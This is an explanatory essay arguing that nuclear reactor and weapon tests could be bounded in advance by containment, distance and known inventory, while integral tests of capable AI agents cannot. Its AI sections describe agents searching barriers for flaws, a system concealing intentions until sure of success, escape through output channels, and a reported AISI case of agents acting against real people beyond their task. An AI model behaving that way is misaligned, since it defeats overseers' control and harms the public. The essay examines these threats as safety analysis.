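# Why physical containment bounds reactor and weapon tests but not tests of capable AI agents

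## What makes a dangerous test safe to run?

Physical containment means limiting the harm of a dangerous test by putting distance, solid barriers and time between the test and everyone else. From the 1950s, nuclear engineers in the United States relied on it when they deliberately pushed reactors into conditions that no power station should reach. In July 1954 a team from Argonne National Laboratory blew up a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert. In January 1965 Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory did much the same to a nuclear rocket engine in Nevada. According to Fultyn (1968), *Environmental Effects of the Kiwi-TNT Effluent*, that test aimed to learn how the reactor behaved and what the escaping radioactive material did to its surroundings. The engine sat on an expendable railroad car, on a plain that Time's *Nuclear Energy Destruction on Jackass Flats* called "desolate".

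Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a comparable reason to want such tests but no obvious place to hold them. Some of their systems are now *agents*, which choose and carry out a series of actions, using tools, to reach an objective. An agent may browse the web, write and run programs, or send messages. Testing how an agent behaves when it really could cause a catastrophe would not be much safer in a desert, because an agent acts through computer networks and people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents in a cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026 acted against real people in ways their task did not call for. AISI had given the agents internet access.

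### Predicting and bounding

A *bound* is a limit on the harm outside a boundary, established before a test and valid whatever happens inside. It does not have to be derived from a prediction of what the device will do.

If someone trips while carrying a bucket holding ten litres of water across a kitchen, nobody can predict the shape of the splash or how far the drops will fly. But everybody knows that no more than ten litres will land on the floor. That limit comes from the size of the bucket, and it would be the same if there were no science of splashing.

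Let B be the set of everything the device could physically do, and let H(b) be the harm outside the boundary if it does b. A prediction picks out one b, or a few likely ones. A bound is a number M such that H(b) ≤ M for every b in B. Finding M requires knowing some quantity that limits the harm for every b, such as the *inventory*, the stock of energy or harmful material that a hazard can release, but it doesn't require predicting which b will happen.

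The BORAX-I reactor test was more destructive than predicted, but its consequences stayed within the worst case estimated beforehand. Dietrich reported in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* that the test released about 135 megawatt-seconds of energy instead of the expected 80 or so, and that most of the core melted, when the experimenters had expected to lose about 4% of the fuel plates. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), Walter Zinn of Argonne had told the Atomic Energy Commission before the test that the "worst situation imaginable" was closing the immediate site for some weeks of decontamination. Dietrich found no widespread dangerous dispersal of radioactive material.

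Zinn used the word "imaginable", which is weaker than "possible". A bound can be wrong if someone miscounts the inventory or leaves a route out of the calculation. But bounds and predictions fail for different reasons, and an engineer can check a bound without first understanding the explosion.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Reactor engineers test pieces of a reactor on a bench, and they also run whole reactors to destruction. A *separate-effects test* examines one process or component in isolation. An *integral test* runs the whole system, so that its processes interact as they would in a real accident or in real use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors, wants both kinds of evidence behind any computer model of an accident. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) requires separate-effects tests to establish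 that the model handles each important physical process, and with what uncertainty. It also requires integral tests to establish that the model gets the interactions right.

Interactions between parts need their own test because they don't occur when the parts are tested separately. In a reactor like BORAX-I, the water carries heat away from the fuel and keeps the chain reaction going by slowing the neutrons. If the power jumps, the fuel heats the water and some of it turns to steam. The steam pushes water out of the core, fewer neutrons slow down, and the power falls again. Testing a fuel plate or a tank of hot water on its own would not show this effect. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the conventional opinion before the tests was that steam bubbles would make a reactor erratic. It took experiments on a running reactor to overturn that opinion.

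Some interactions also stay hidden until conditions are severe enough. In *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program*, Miller, Sola and McCardell (1964) described a later Idaho series in which two tests brought small fractions of a core to melting temperature and nothing else unusual happened. The final test partly melted about 35% of the core, and large pressures suddenly followed. If the experimenters had stopped one test earlier, they would have honestly reported that melting a little fuel was uneventful.

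For an AI agent, a separate-effects test might ask a model questions about computer intrusion, or check whether a monitoring program flags a suspicious command. An integral test would run the agent with its tools, monitors and human supervisors all in place, for as long as a real task lasts. How well a monitor works depends partly on how the agent behaves when monitored, which a test on sample commands doesn't measure.

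### The critical regime

The integral test that matters most for AI takes place in the *critical regime*, the range of capability in which a system could cause catastrophic, irreversible harm if it tried to. (The term is unrelated to criticality in a reactor, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.) The idea owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in *AGI Ruin* that people have to get such a system right on the "first critical try" because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to learn from it. He grants that weaker systems yield plenty of information, but argues that some problems may not appear until the system is dangerous.

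*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, gives the example of someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. If Bob behaves well, that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because his options would be different from those he has in the town, where people are watching him and can still throw him out.

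Researchers could test an AI by convincing it that it could seize power when it can't, then watching what it does. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that this tests only systems weak enough to be fooled. To apply the result to a stronger system, researchers would need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it grows more capable, and that theory would be untested. Their answer seems right, though it does not make such experiments worthless. Yudkowsky allows that producing a problem early, in a laboratory, helps to the extent that researchers foresee it, manage to cause it, and find a solution that still works later.

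Nuclear engineers extrapolate too. Another NRC report, on judging accident models, provides for integral data from test facilities smaller than a real plant, and for separate-effects tests where full-scale data do not exist. But engineers can use established physics to apply results from a small facility to a large plant. The NRC reviewers look for equations that conserve mass, momentum and energy, an analysis of how the phenomena change with scale, and checks over the entire range of conditions in the accident. AI researchers have no comparably established theory of how an agent behaves. So an integral test at full strength seems, if anything, more necessary for agents than it was for reactors.

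People disagree about whether any AI system will ever enter the critical regime. A reviewer of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called its thesis of extinction unproven and listed three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. If no AI could do catastrophic harm, there would be nothing to test in the critical regime. But uncertainty about whether one could is a reason to want a bound on the harm a test can do. The BORAX team did not have to settle how violent the excursion would be before they ran it, because the harm would be limited even if their estimate was wrong.

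### Four conditions for a bound

Four conditions explain how people can state a bound in advance in the cases that matter for comparing nuclear tests with AI tests. The list was made for this comparison and is not a standard one from nuclear engineering or AI safety.

One condition is a *known inventory*. Before the test, someone can count the most that the hazard could release: ten litres in the bucket, a measured load of uranium in the reactor. Nuclear weapons roughly meet this condition too, since engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it, as Soares and Yudkowsky note in another part of their supplement, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* With an AI agent, it is hard even to know what to count, because the electricity in its computers is not what makes it dangerous. In Yudkowsky's usual scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to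 companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the products into the beginnings of a weapon. That is speculation about a system far beyond any that exists, but the harm arises in an ordinary way. It draws on material, money and labour that belong to other people and sit outside the test, so counting what is inside the test does not show how much harm the agent could do.

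A desert is useful for testing because radioactive hazards *weaken with distance and time*. A radioactive cloud thins as it spreads and its activity decays, so for a given inventory of radioactive material, people are safe at some distance. A copy of a program, however, runs as well on another continent a year later as it did where it started, and it can make further copies. Soares and Yudkowsky also contrast this with weapons, noting that one bomb in a laboratory does not turn into 100,000 bombs a week later.

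Safety also depends on the *indifference of the hazard to its barriers*, meaning that the hazard does not search for a way past them. A *barrier* is anything that keeps a hazard in, such as a steel shell, rock, a laboratory wall, or an isolated computer network. Spilled water runs where the floor slopes. It may get past a towel across the doorway, but if the towel holds, the water will not head for the window instead. Because physics determines how the hazard presses on the barrier, an engineer can calculate how much pressure to design for. An agent with an objective may treat the barrier as another obstacle and search it for flaws, in which case the barrier is only as strong as its weakest point.

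Some of those flaws are there by design. A *channel* is any route by which a system inside a barrier can affect something outside it, including the people who read its output. Yudkowsky conjectures that a system much smarter than its readers could probably escape just by producing output for them. Even if he is wrong, a test is useful only if someone reads its results, so any useful experiment on an agent leaves at least one channel open.

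The remaining condition is *time to respond*, meaning that people can notice trouble and act before the harm reaches them. The explosion at BORAX-I was almost instantaneous, but the cloud travelled at the speed of the wind, and drivers had warmed up the evacuation buses before the test began. An agent can act at the speed of its computers, and its early steps may not look like trouble. Yudkowsky worries about a system that conceals its intentions until it is sure of success. The operators of such a system would have time to act but would see no reason to.

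The importance of each condition varies from case to case. If the inventory is small enough, the other conditions hardly matter. Barriers and distance can each make up for a lack of the other. If a hazard meets none of the four conditions, there is no obvious way to bound the harm it could do.

### The argument

The case against a comparable bound for AI can now be set out in steps.

1. A bound needs some feature of the hazard or its surroundings that limits the harm whatever happens inside the boundary. In nuclear tests, known inventory, weakening with distance and time, indifference to barriers and time to respond supplied it.
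2. Reactor and weapon tests largely met these conditions.
3. A capable agent in the critical regime fails them.
4. Tests of an agent's parts, and tests of weaker agents, leave open how the whole system would behave in the critical regime. An integral test there would observe it directly.
5. So the test that would tell researchers the most is one for which nobody can state, beforehand, a bound like the one BORAX-I had.

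The argument depends mostly on the claim that capable agents fail the conditions, which is a matter of degree. A weak agent is bounded by its own weakness. Yudkowsky calls such systems "passively safe" and gives a sponge as the extreme case. This protection shrinks as capability grows, and nobody knows at which model it will be gone. The claim about nuclear tests includes the word "largely" because some of them did exceed their limits. The conclusion is about what anyone can promise before a test. A test without a bound may well turn out to be harmless, but its operators would find this out only by running it.

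Other critics reject the nuclear comparison for a different reason. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) object that AI development spans many firms and countries, and that it is almost impossible to stop an openly released model from spreading, whereas reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed. They are concerned with who ends up with the technology, but the argument about bounds would apply even if one careful laboratory held the only copy of a model.

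## How is the harm from a reactor accident bounded in advance?

The BORAX-I crew kept everyone about half a mile from the reactor and waited for the right wind. A commercial power station has to be safe for decades, in any weather, with towns nearby, so its builders needed a general way to work out how much distance was enough. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed US reactors before the NRC existed, set one out in its *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962). An applicant assumed that a major accident had happened, calculated the radiation dose at various distances, and used those doses to set the boundaries of the site.

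AEC staff worked through an example accident in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), usually called TID-14844. The main coolant pipe of a water-cooled reactor breaks, the water flashes to steam, the core melts, and part of its radioactive content escapes into the building. The staff called this the "maximum credible accident", meaning that no other accident considered believable would do more harm. They acknowledged that nobody could predict how much material would leave the fuel, so they assumed an amount. Engineers call such an assumption a *source term*, which specifies the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that escapes in a reactor accident.

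### From reactor power to a dose

The calculation starts from the reactor's power, which determines how much radioactive material it holds. Most of a reactor's radioactivity comes from fission products, the fragments of split uranium atoms. Producing one megawatt of heat takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ fissions a second, and about 2.9% of them lead to an atom of iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. After some weeks of running, iodine-131 decays as fast as the reactor makes it, so the amount levels off at about 25,000 curies per megawatt. One curie is 37 billion decays a second.

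Iodine gets most of the attention because it escapes easily from hot fuel, people breathe it in, and the body concentrates it in the thyroid gland. The table shows the calculation for iodine-131 in a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, under the assumptions of DiNunno and colleagues.

| Stage | Iodine-131 (curies) |
|---|---|
| In the core | 25 million |
| Escapes into the building (half) | 12.5 million |
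| Stays airborne there (half of that) | 6.3 million |
| Leaks outdoors in the first two hours | 520 |
| Breathed in by someone one kilometre downwind | 0.00013 |

The largest reduction in the amount of radioactive material released comes from the containment building, a sealed shell around the reactor. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that it would leak 0.1% of its contents a day, or less than 0.01% in two hours.

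The weather accounts for the next drop. The escaping gas drifts downwind and spreads sideways and upwards. If Q curies leak out, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure the width and height of the cloud, a person breathing at rate R directly in its path takes in

A = R × Q / (π × u × σy × σz).

In the example, the wind blows at one metre per second. One kilometre downwind, the cloud is about 50 metres wide and 9 metres high. Its width and height both grow in proportion to d^0.75, where d is the distance, so the dose is inversely proportional to d^1.5. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the dose to a little over a third.

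The last step converts curies into a dose in rem, a unit that accounts for radiation's biological effect. The inhaled iodine-131 gives the thyroid about 190 rem, and the other kinds of iodine bring the total to about 355. The AEC's limit at the boundary was 300 rem to the thyroid, or 25 rem to the whole body, over two hours. One kilometre is therefore slightly too close, and DiNunno and colleagues calculated a distance of 0.67 miles, or just under 1.1 kilometres. They also calculated the distance needed to limit the dose from radiation coming directly from the building, and used the greater of the two distances.

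Many of the assumptions in the example were deliberately pessimistic. It assumes unusually still air and a wind that never changes direction, though shifts in the wind over several days could cut the dose by an estimated factor of 2 to 50. It also leaves out the effect of water sprays and filters, which could reduce the airborne iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

But they also listed ways an accident could be worse than they had calculated. The core could release up to six times as much radioactivity as they had assumed, and up to 99 times as much of the long-lived material. If the containment building failed at the outset, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude" because, as the table shows, the building holds about 12,000 times as much airborne iodine-131 after the melting as leaks out in two hours. So the calculation bounded the harm only if the building held.

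### Three distances

The AEC's dose limits defined two areas around the reactor. The *exclusion area* is the land where the reactor's operator controls who may enter or stay. Someone standing at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The *low population zone* surrounds the exclusion area, and people may live there if they are few enough that they could probably be evacuated or sheltered in time. The same limits apply at the zone's outer edge, but to a person who stays there while the entire radioactive cloud passes.

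This makes the low population zone much larger. For the 1,000-megawatt reactor it reaches 10.3 miles, because about 72,000 curies of iodine-131 leak out over the whole accident, compared with 520 in the first two hours. That is only about 1% of the iodine-131 that was airborne in the building. The rest decays before it can get out, so a slow leak by itself greatly reduces the release.

The third distance is to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. It has to be at least one and one-third times the radius of the low population zone, or 13.7 miles in this case. The AEC added it partly because accidents worse than the "maximum credible" one were conceivable, and nobody could count on evacuating a city.

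An earlier proposal went further. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts advising the AEC, suggested criteria that covered the failure of every barrier. Writing for the committee in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*, Silverman (1960) said that even the most serious possible accident should not kill a catastrophic number of people. As an example, he suggested that nobody in a sizeable town should receive more than 300 rem if all the barriers failed and most of the fission products escaped. This criterion comes much closer to a bound that holds whatever happens inside the reactor.

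The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) listed avoiding catastrophic loss of life as an objective in its 1961 draft rule. According to Parillo's *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (2019), several commenters objected to that wording, and the AEC left its list of objectives out of the final rule. The rule still required a minimum distance to the nearest town, but it set no dose limit for an accident in which containment fails.

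The dose limits were partly a matter of convention. The 25 rem limit matched the dose that a radiation worker might take once in a lifetime in an emergency, and the AEC said it was not an acceptable dose for the public. Parillo, an NRC engineer petitioning as an individual, calls the 300 rem limit for the thyroid "somewhat arbitrary", since the radiation standards of the time would have implied 150. The AEC also wanted the calculated distances to roughly match those at sites it had already approved, but the match was loose. For Consolidated Edison's 585-megawatt reactor, DiNunno and colleagues calculated an exclusion distance of 0.48 miles, while the actual distance was 0.30.

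The arithmetic can be rigorous, but the method still rests on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. FindLaw's (2025) copy of the federal code still contains the 1962 wording of the limits. For plants that have applied since January 1997, the NRC instead uses a single limit of 25 rem that combines the doses to different organs. Parillo points out that this can allow a considerably higher thyroid dose than the old limit of 300 rem.

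### Distance in place of knowledge

Around 1950, before most reactors had containment buildings, the AEC's safety advisers set the radius of a reactor's exclusion area, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its thermal power in kilowatts. A 50-megawatt (50,000-kilowatt) reactor therefore needed a radius of about 2.2 miles. A modern 3,000-megawatt reactor would need about 17 miles, enclosing more than 900 square miles. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the rule required the same amount of empty land per kilowatt for every reactor.

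Few electricity companies could buy that much land near their customers. General Electric had already shown another way in the early 1950s, when it put a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, inside a steel sphere 225 feet across. By 1962 all the licensed power and test reactors near inhabited areas had some kind of containment vessel. The change in distances, in miles, looks like this:

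| Heat output | Exclusion radius, rule of about 1950 | Exclusion radius, 1962 example | Low population zone, 1962 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 2.2 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 500 MW | 7.1 | 0.43 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 MW | 10.0 | 0.67 | 10.3 |
| 1,500 MW | 12.2 | 0.88 | 13.3 |

For the larger reactors, the old exclusion radius is close to the radius of the new low population zone, so people could now live on most of the land that the old rule would have kept empty. Their safety depended on a reactor building that leaked slowly and on timely evacuation.

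The distance a reactor needed also depended on how well people understood it. Engineers who could not predict a reactor's behavior could still put it further away. Silverman wrote that new and unproven designs should go to isolated sites, with the degree of isolation depending on "the lack of certainty as to the safe behavior of the reactor". The 1961 draft of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* used almost the same words and stated that this uncertainty would lead to more isolated sites.

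Distance protects people from a release even if no one has identified the fault that would cause it. Four miles of desert dilute a radioactive cloud in the same way whether a valve stuck or a designer misunderstood the physics. It is therefore reasonable to give a poorly understood reactor more room than a familiar one of the same power, even if both contain the same amount of radioactive material.

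The final rule of 1962 weakened the principle. Many commenters on the draft had complained that it relied too heavily on isolation and left too little room for engineered safeguards. In the final rule, the AEC wrote that "either site isolation or engineered features" should reflect the lack of certainty. Substituting an engineered feature for isolation is reasonable when the feature has been proven. But for a poorly understood reactor, it may mean relying on a safety system designed with the same incomplete understanding.

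Parillo reports that by the late 1970s some people at the NRC worried that engineers could make almost any site pass the dose calculation by adding enough safety systems. A task force recommended fixed minimum distances instead, but the proposal drew many objections and the NRC kept the calculation.

### Testing reactors in the dangerous regime

The experimenters at BORAX-I and in Nevada had to plan for explosions more violent than any power station was supposed to produce. They could do so largely because their reactors contained very few fission products.

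Argonne's engineers worked up to the explosion at BORAX-I. Each test began with the reactor at about one watt. Springs then shot a control rod out of the core, and the power rose until steam shut the reaction down. In 1953 the engineers made the tests gradually more severe, stopping when the pressure bent the fuel plates. For the last test, in July 1954, they used a rod whose removal would make the reactor's power multiply by about 2.7 every 2.6 thousandths of a second. According to Dietrich, the power peaked somewhere between 13 and 20 billion watts.

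The safety precautions were simple. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the meteorologist called the test off on 21 July because the wind was blowing the wrong way. The next morning, according to its *Proving the Principle* (2024), smoke bombs around the site showed the wind direction, and highway patrol officers stood ready to close the nearby road. The crew watched from a control trailer half a mile away. Pieces of fuel plate landed 200 to 300 feet from the reactor.

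The explosion released 135 megawatt-seconds of energy, which a 1,000-megawatt power reactor produces in about a seventh of a second. So although it was violent, it could make only a tiny quantity of new fission products compared with what builds up in such a reactor over months.

Los Alamos applied the same idea to KIWI-TNT, the rocket engine it destroyed in 1965. Fultyn reports that the engineers altered the control mechanisms to turn about 100 times faster than normal, and that the reactor held no fission products beforehand. A few days before the test, they expected 36% of the core to vaporise and the products of about 7 × 10²⁰ fissions to escape. Between 5 and 20% of the core vaporised, and about 67% of the products of 3.1 × 10²⁰ fissions escaped. This release was a little under a third of the predicted amount.

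The reactor had no containment building, so limiting people's exposure depended almost entirely on distance and weather. Time reported that the scientists watched from a control building two miles away. They required a steady wind from the north-east and had placed air samplers in arcs up to 50 miles downwind. The highest dose anyone outside the site could have received was 0.0057 rad, about 15 miles away. A rad of this kind of radiation is roughly a rem, so that is less than 1/4,000 of the 25 rem in the siting rule. An aircraft followed the cloud over Los Angeles and out to the Pacific, but none of the milk samples contained fresh fission products.

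But radioactive material doesn't thin out evenly. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that fallout from a reactor experiment at Jackass Flats, probably this one, reached the Newhall-Fillmore area of Southern California, while many places closer to the reactor showed no increase. A bound based on distance has to cover the most heavily exposed place, even if it is far from the reactor.

Engineers made this kind of estimate before other destructive tests. The *Spert I Low-Enrichment Oxide Core Destructive Tests Program Safety Analysis Report* combined pessimistic assumptions about the release and the weather with controls on the site, and found no significant hazard to staff or the public.

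BORAX-I and KIWI-TNT tested sudden power surges. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho more closely matched the pipe break in the siting calculation. It was a working 50-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in power stations, with pumps, a steam generator and emergency cooling, all inside a containment building. An early plan was to let the core melt, but by the time LOFT began its nuclear tests in 1978, the aim was to find out whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown.

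In the first of these tests, the operators simulated a large pipe break and let the cooling system respond. The fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted, in part because water rewetted it early. Establishing this required an integral test, because the result depended on how water flowed through the whole system.

LOFT's last test, in July 1985, went much further. The operators drained coolant and withheld the emergency water until fuel in the central bundle had passed about 1,800 °C. When the water came in, it made the damage worse for a while, because steam reacts with the hot metal casing of the fuel and gives off heat and hydrogen. The test severely damaged part of a real reactor core, but an insulating wall around the central bundle protected the rest, and the experimenters kept the containment building around the core.

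### When the containment can fail

The siting calculation treated core melting and containment leakage as independent. That became hard to defend in 1966 and 1967. The AEC's advisers and a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that if emergency cooling failed in the much larger reactors then on order, a molten core might break through the containment.

Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat, known as *decay heat*. Just after shutdown, this is 6 or 7% of the reactor's previous power. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, that is about 200 megawatts, falling to about 15 megawatts after a day. Without cooling, the fuel melts and can then damage the steel and concrete beneath it.

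Silverman's committee had asked for three or more *independent* barriers. But if the heat that melts the fuel also destroys the building, the barriers are not independent, and the assumed leak of 0.1% a day no longer holds. The engineers had misjudged the strength of the barrier, but none of the four conditions had really failed. The inventory was still known, and the hazard still did not adapt to its barriers. Distance, decay and the size of the inventory would still have limited the harm, but at a much higher level. From then on, regulators put more effort into emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

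The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began during a test that its planners had treated as mainly electrical. On 26 April 1986 the operators were testing whether a turbine running down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They ran the reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable, with too many control rods withdrawn. In this reactor extra steam increased the power, the opposite of what happened at BORAX-I. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the power too, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

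The operators inside the Chernobyl plant did not have enough time to respond. The authorities outside had some time, but they took about 36 hours to begin evacuating Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people about three kilometres away. The reactor had no Western-style containment building to hold back the release, and a fire fed it for about ten days. Many children developed thyroid cancer after drinking contaminated milk. The fallout weakened with distance, but it still led to restrictions on sheep farming in Britain that lasted until 2012.

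Still, the reactor could not release more radioactive material than it contained, and most of the uranium fuel stayed in the ruins. Iodine-131 halves every eight days, so after about 80 days only a thousandth of it was left. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, which is why people still cannot live in much of the surrounding zone. The reactor held far more radioactive material than BORAX-I, and its operators had not prepared for an explosion because they did not think their test risked one.

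At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the chain reactions stopped as they should when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami that followed cut the power for cooling and disabled almost all the emergency generators. Decay heat then melted the cores of three reactors. Hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings, and the containments leaked.

The operators had hours to respond but had lost most of the equipment they needed. The time was more useful outside the plant. By the evening of the next day, the government had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. Wind carried much of the release out over the Pacific, and the damaged containments still held back enough that the total was very roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the evacuation itself caused deaths, especially among hospital patients and the elderly.

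Fukushima also showed how the inventory can be underestimated. The AEC's 1962 rule allowed an applicant to calculate boundaries for neighbouring reactors separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled several reactors at once, so the relevant inventory was everything that a common cause could release, even if no reactor set off its neighbour.

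### Smaller boundaries

Engineers are now using better knowledge of particular reactors to argue for placing the boundary closer to the reactor. In his master's thesis, *Methodology for Evaluating Non-LWR Risk Metrics and Optimizing the Exclusion Area Boundary* (2025), Hase examined a gas-cooled plant with four 350-megawatt reactors. He moved the boundary inwards from the usual 425 metres until the plant reached one of three risk limits, which happened just under 49 metres from the reactor building.

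Much of Hase's method resembles the one the AEC's staff used in 1962. He assumes still air and a wind of one metre a second, calculates how the release spreads, and converts it to a dose. But he starts from separate source terms for many accident sequences and weights each sequence by its expected frequency. The first limit he reaches is a fatal cancer risk of two in a million per year of operation. At the new boundary, the worst sequence on his list would give a dose of about 2.3 rem, less than a tenth of the old figure of 25 rem.

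The building contributes little to this result. Its assumed leak rate is one building volume of air a day, 1,000 times the rate in the 1962 example. The releases are small mainly because the fuel in this type of reactor consists of tiny coated particles designed to retain their fission products at high temperatures. The coatings may well be a better barrier than a steel shell around fuel that melts.

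Still, the boundary now depends more on having a complete list of possible accidents. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that the core had melted, whatever the cause, so their calculation covered many causes that nobody had thought of, provided that the containment building held. In Hase's calculation, an accident sequence that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated risk, so it does not move the boundary outwards.

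## Did distance and burial hold when weapon tests went wrong?

A reactor's containment building may never have to contain anything, but a weapon test is meant to produce an explosion, and no building next to it could survive. The people who ran US nuclear tests therefore kept everyone else far away or, increasingly from 1957, buried the bomb. They chose the distance or depth partly based on the bomb's *yield*, the energy it releases, which is measured by the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy released by a million tons.

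### How far a blast reaches

An explosion in air drives out a shock wave. The damage depends largely on the *overpressure*, meaning how far the pressure in the wave rises above normal air pressure. As the wave moves outwards, its energy spreads through a growing ball of air, whose volume is proportional to the cube of its radius. The overpressure depends roughly on the energy per unit of volume. So if W is the yield and R is the distance at which the overpressure has dropped to some chosen value, W/R³ is the same for every bomb, and

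R ∝ W^(1/3).

Under cube-root scaling, a bomb needs eight times the yield to double the distance at which its blast breaks windows. Even a large error in the predicted yield therefore causes a fairly small error in the safe distance.

The United States made an error of this kind on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its Castle Bravo test released about 15 megatons, 2.5 times the usually cited prediction of about 6. The cube root of 2.5 is only about 1.36, so a ship that would have been just far enough away at 30 miles needed to be about 41 miles away.

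The yield prediction for the Castle Bravo test was wrong, but the blast stayed within the upper limit the planners had allowed for. According to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), the task force's scientists had asked the designers at Los Alamos for the device's maximum possible yield. The designers put it at 15 megatons, well above their best estimate, and sent the figure by telegram eleven days before the test. The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had gone further and told the planners to space the aircraft for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

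### The fallout from Castle Bravo

Cube-root scaling does not work for fallout, the radioactive debris that falls back to the ground. The amount depends mainly on how much of the yield comes from fission, and where it lands depends on the cloud's shape and the winds at every height. Bravo exploded on a coral reef, and its fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral coated with fission products.

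The planners had little experience of such large explosions. After the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952, searchers accounted for only about 5% of the debris. One explanation was that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would disperse and decay before it came down. The task force's weather officer was so convinced of this that he wanted to relax the rules about wind direction. His superiors refused to rely on an unproven theory, but they did assume that debris falling from the stratosphere would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous by then. They therefore modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere.

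They then added safety margins by counting 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, including smaller particles than before, and allowing the debris to spread further to each side. Including the smaller particles was enough to double the area that the task force's ships and aircraft had to avoid. But all these margins applied to the column, and most of the dangerous fallout came from the top of the cloud, which had spread to about 100 miles across. Some of the particles that reached Rongelap Atoll were half a millimetre wide and fell quickly. Potentially lethal fallout began landing on the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles away, within five hours of the explosion.

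Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, told the press that Bravo had contaminated inhabited atolls because the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this explanation, since the important upper winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. They also reject the explanation that the unexpected yield was to blame, because Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its design yield. Union, a later test in the series, released about 7 megatons, and its cloud was already 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

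Scaling up a smaller test would not have predicted the danger to the inhabited atolls either. Before Bravo, scientists at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory had scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada to match the bombs planned for Bikini. After Bravo, scientists repeated the calculation with the true yield and the cube-root rule. Both calculations placed the dangerous fallout well away from the inhabited atolls.

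The table gives the doses, estimated from aerial surveys, that someone who stayed on each atoll would have received from Bravo. For this kind of radiation, one roentgen is roughly equivalent to one rem.

| Atoll | Distance from explosion (miles) | Dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|
| Wotho | 125 | 0.25 |
| Rongelap | 125 | 180 |
| Ujae | 155 | 0.006 |
| Rongerik | 155 | 190 |
| Kwajalein | 275 | 0.15 |
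| Utirik | 315 | 22 |

Rongerik and Ujae were equally far from the Bravo test, but the dose on Rongerik was about 30,000 times higher. The winds and the type of debris mattered much more than the yield. Two months after Bravo, the Yankee test released 13.5 megatons from a barge in the lagoon, and the dose at Rongelap was about 1% of the dose from Bravo.

About 665 islanders received too much radiation. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, people on Rongelap thought the falling powder was snow, and many played in it and ate it. The task force did not evacuate them until 3 March. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* attributes the death of a Japanese crewman on the fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* to the contamination.

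The official Danger Area around the test site was a rectangle of about 335 by 150 miles. Kunkle and Ristvet show that its main purpose was to keep spies and attackers out, though many later writers have taken it for a safety boundary. Its eastern edge ran just west of Ailinginae Atoll so that the people of Rongelap could go on fishing and gathering breadfruit there. To protect people from radiation, the planners used a wedge that stretched 500 miles downwind and could not include inhabited islands. The wedge was long enough but too narrow at its start, because they had underestimated the width of the cloud. After Bravo, the United States closed an area of ocean more than ten times the size of the old rectangle, usually described as about 850 miles across.

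Before the Mike test in 1952, the planners knew so little about fallout from large bombs that they took the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, out to sea for three days. No contamination above the natural background reached Ujelang. Before the Bravo test, they had a calculation that put Rongelap outside the danger area, so they left its people at home. The calculation was wrong, and they should have evacuated Rongelap as a precaution, as they had Ujelang.

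### How rock contains an explosion

Testing a bomb underground gives its designers most of the measurements they want and keeps the debris out of the air. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described how this works in "Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions", a chapter of its report *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989).

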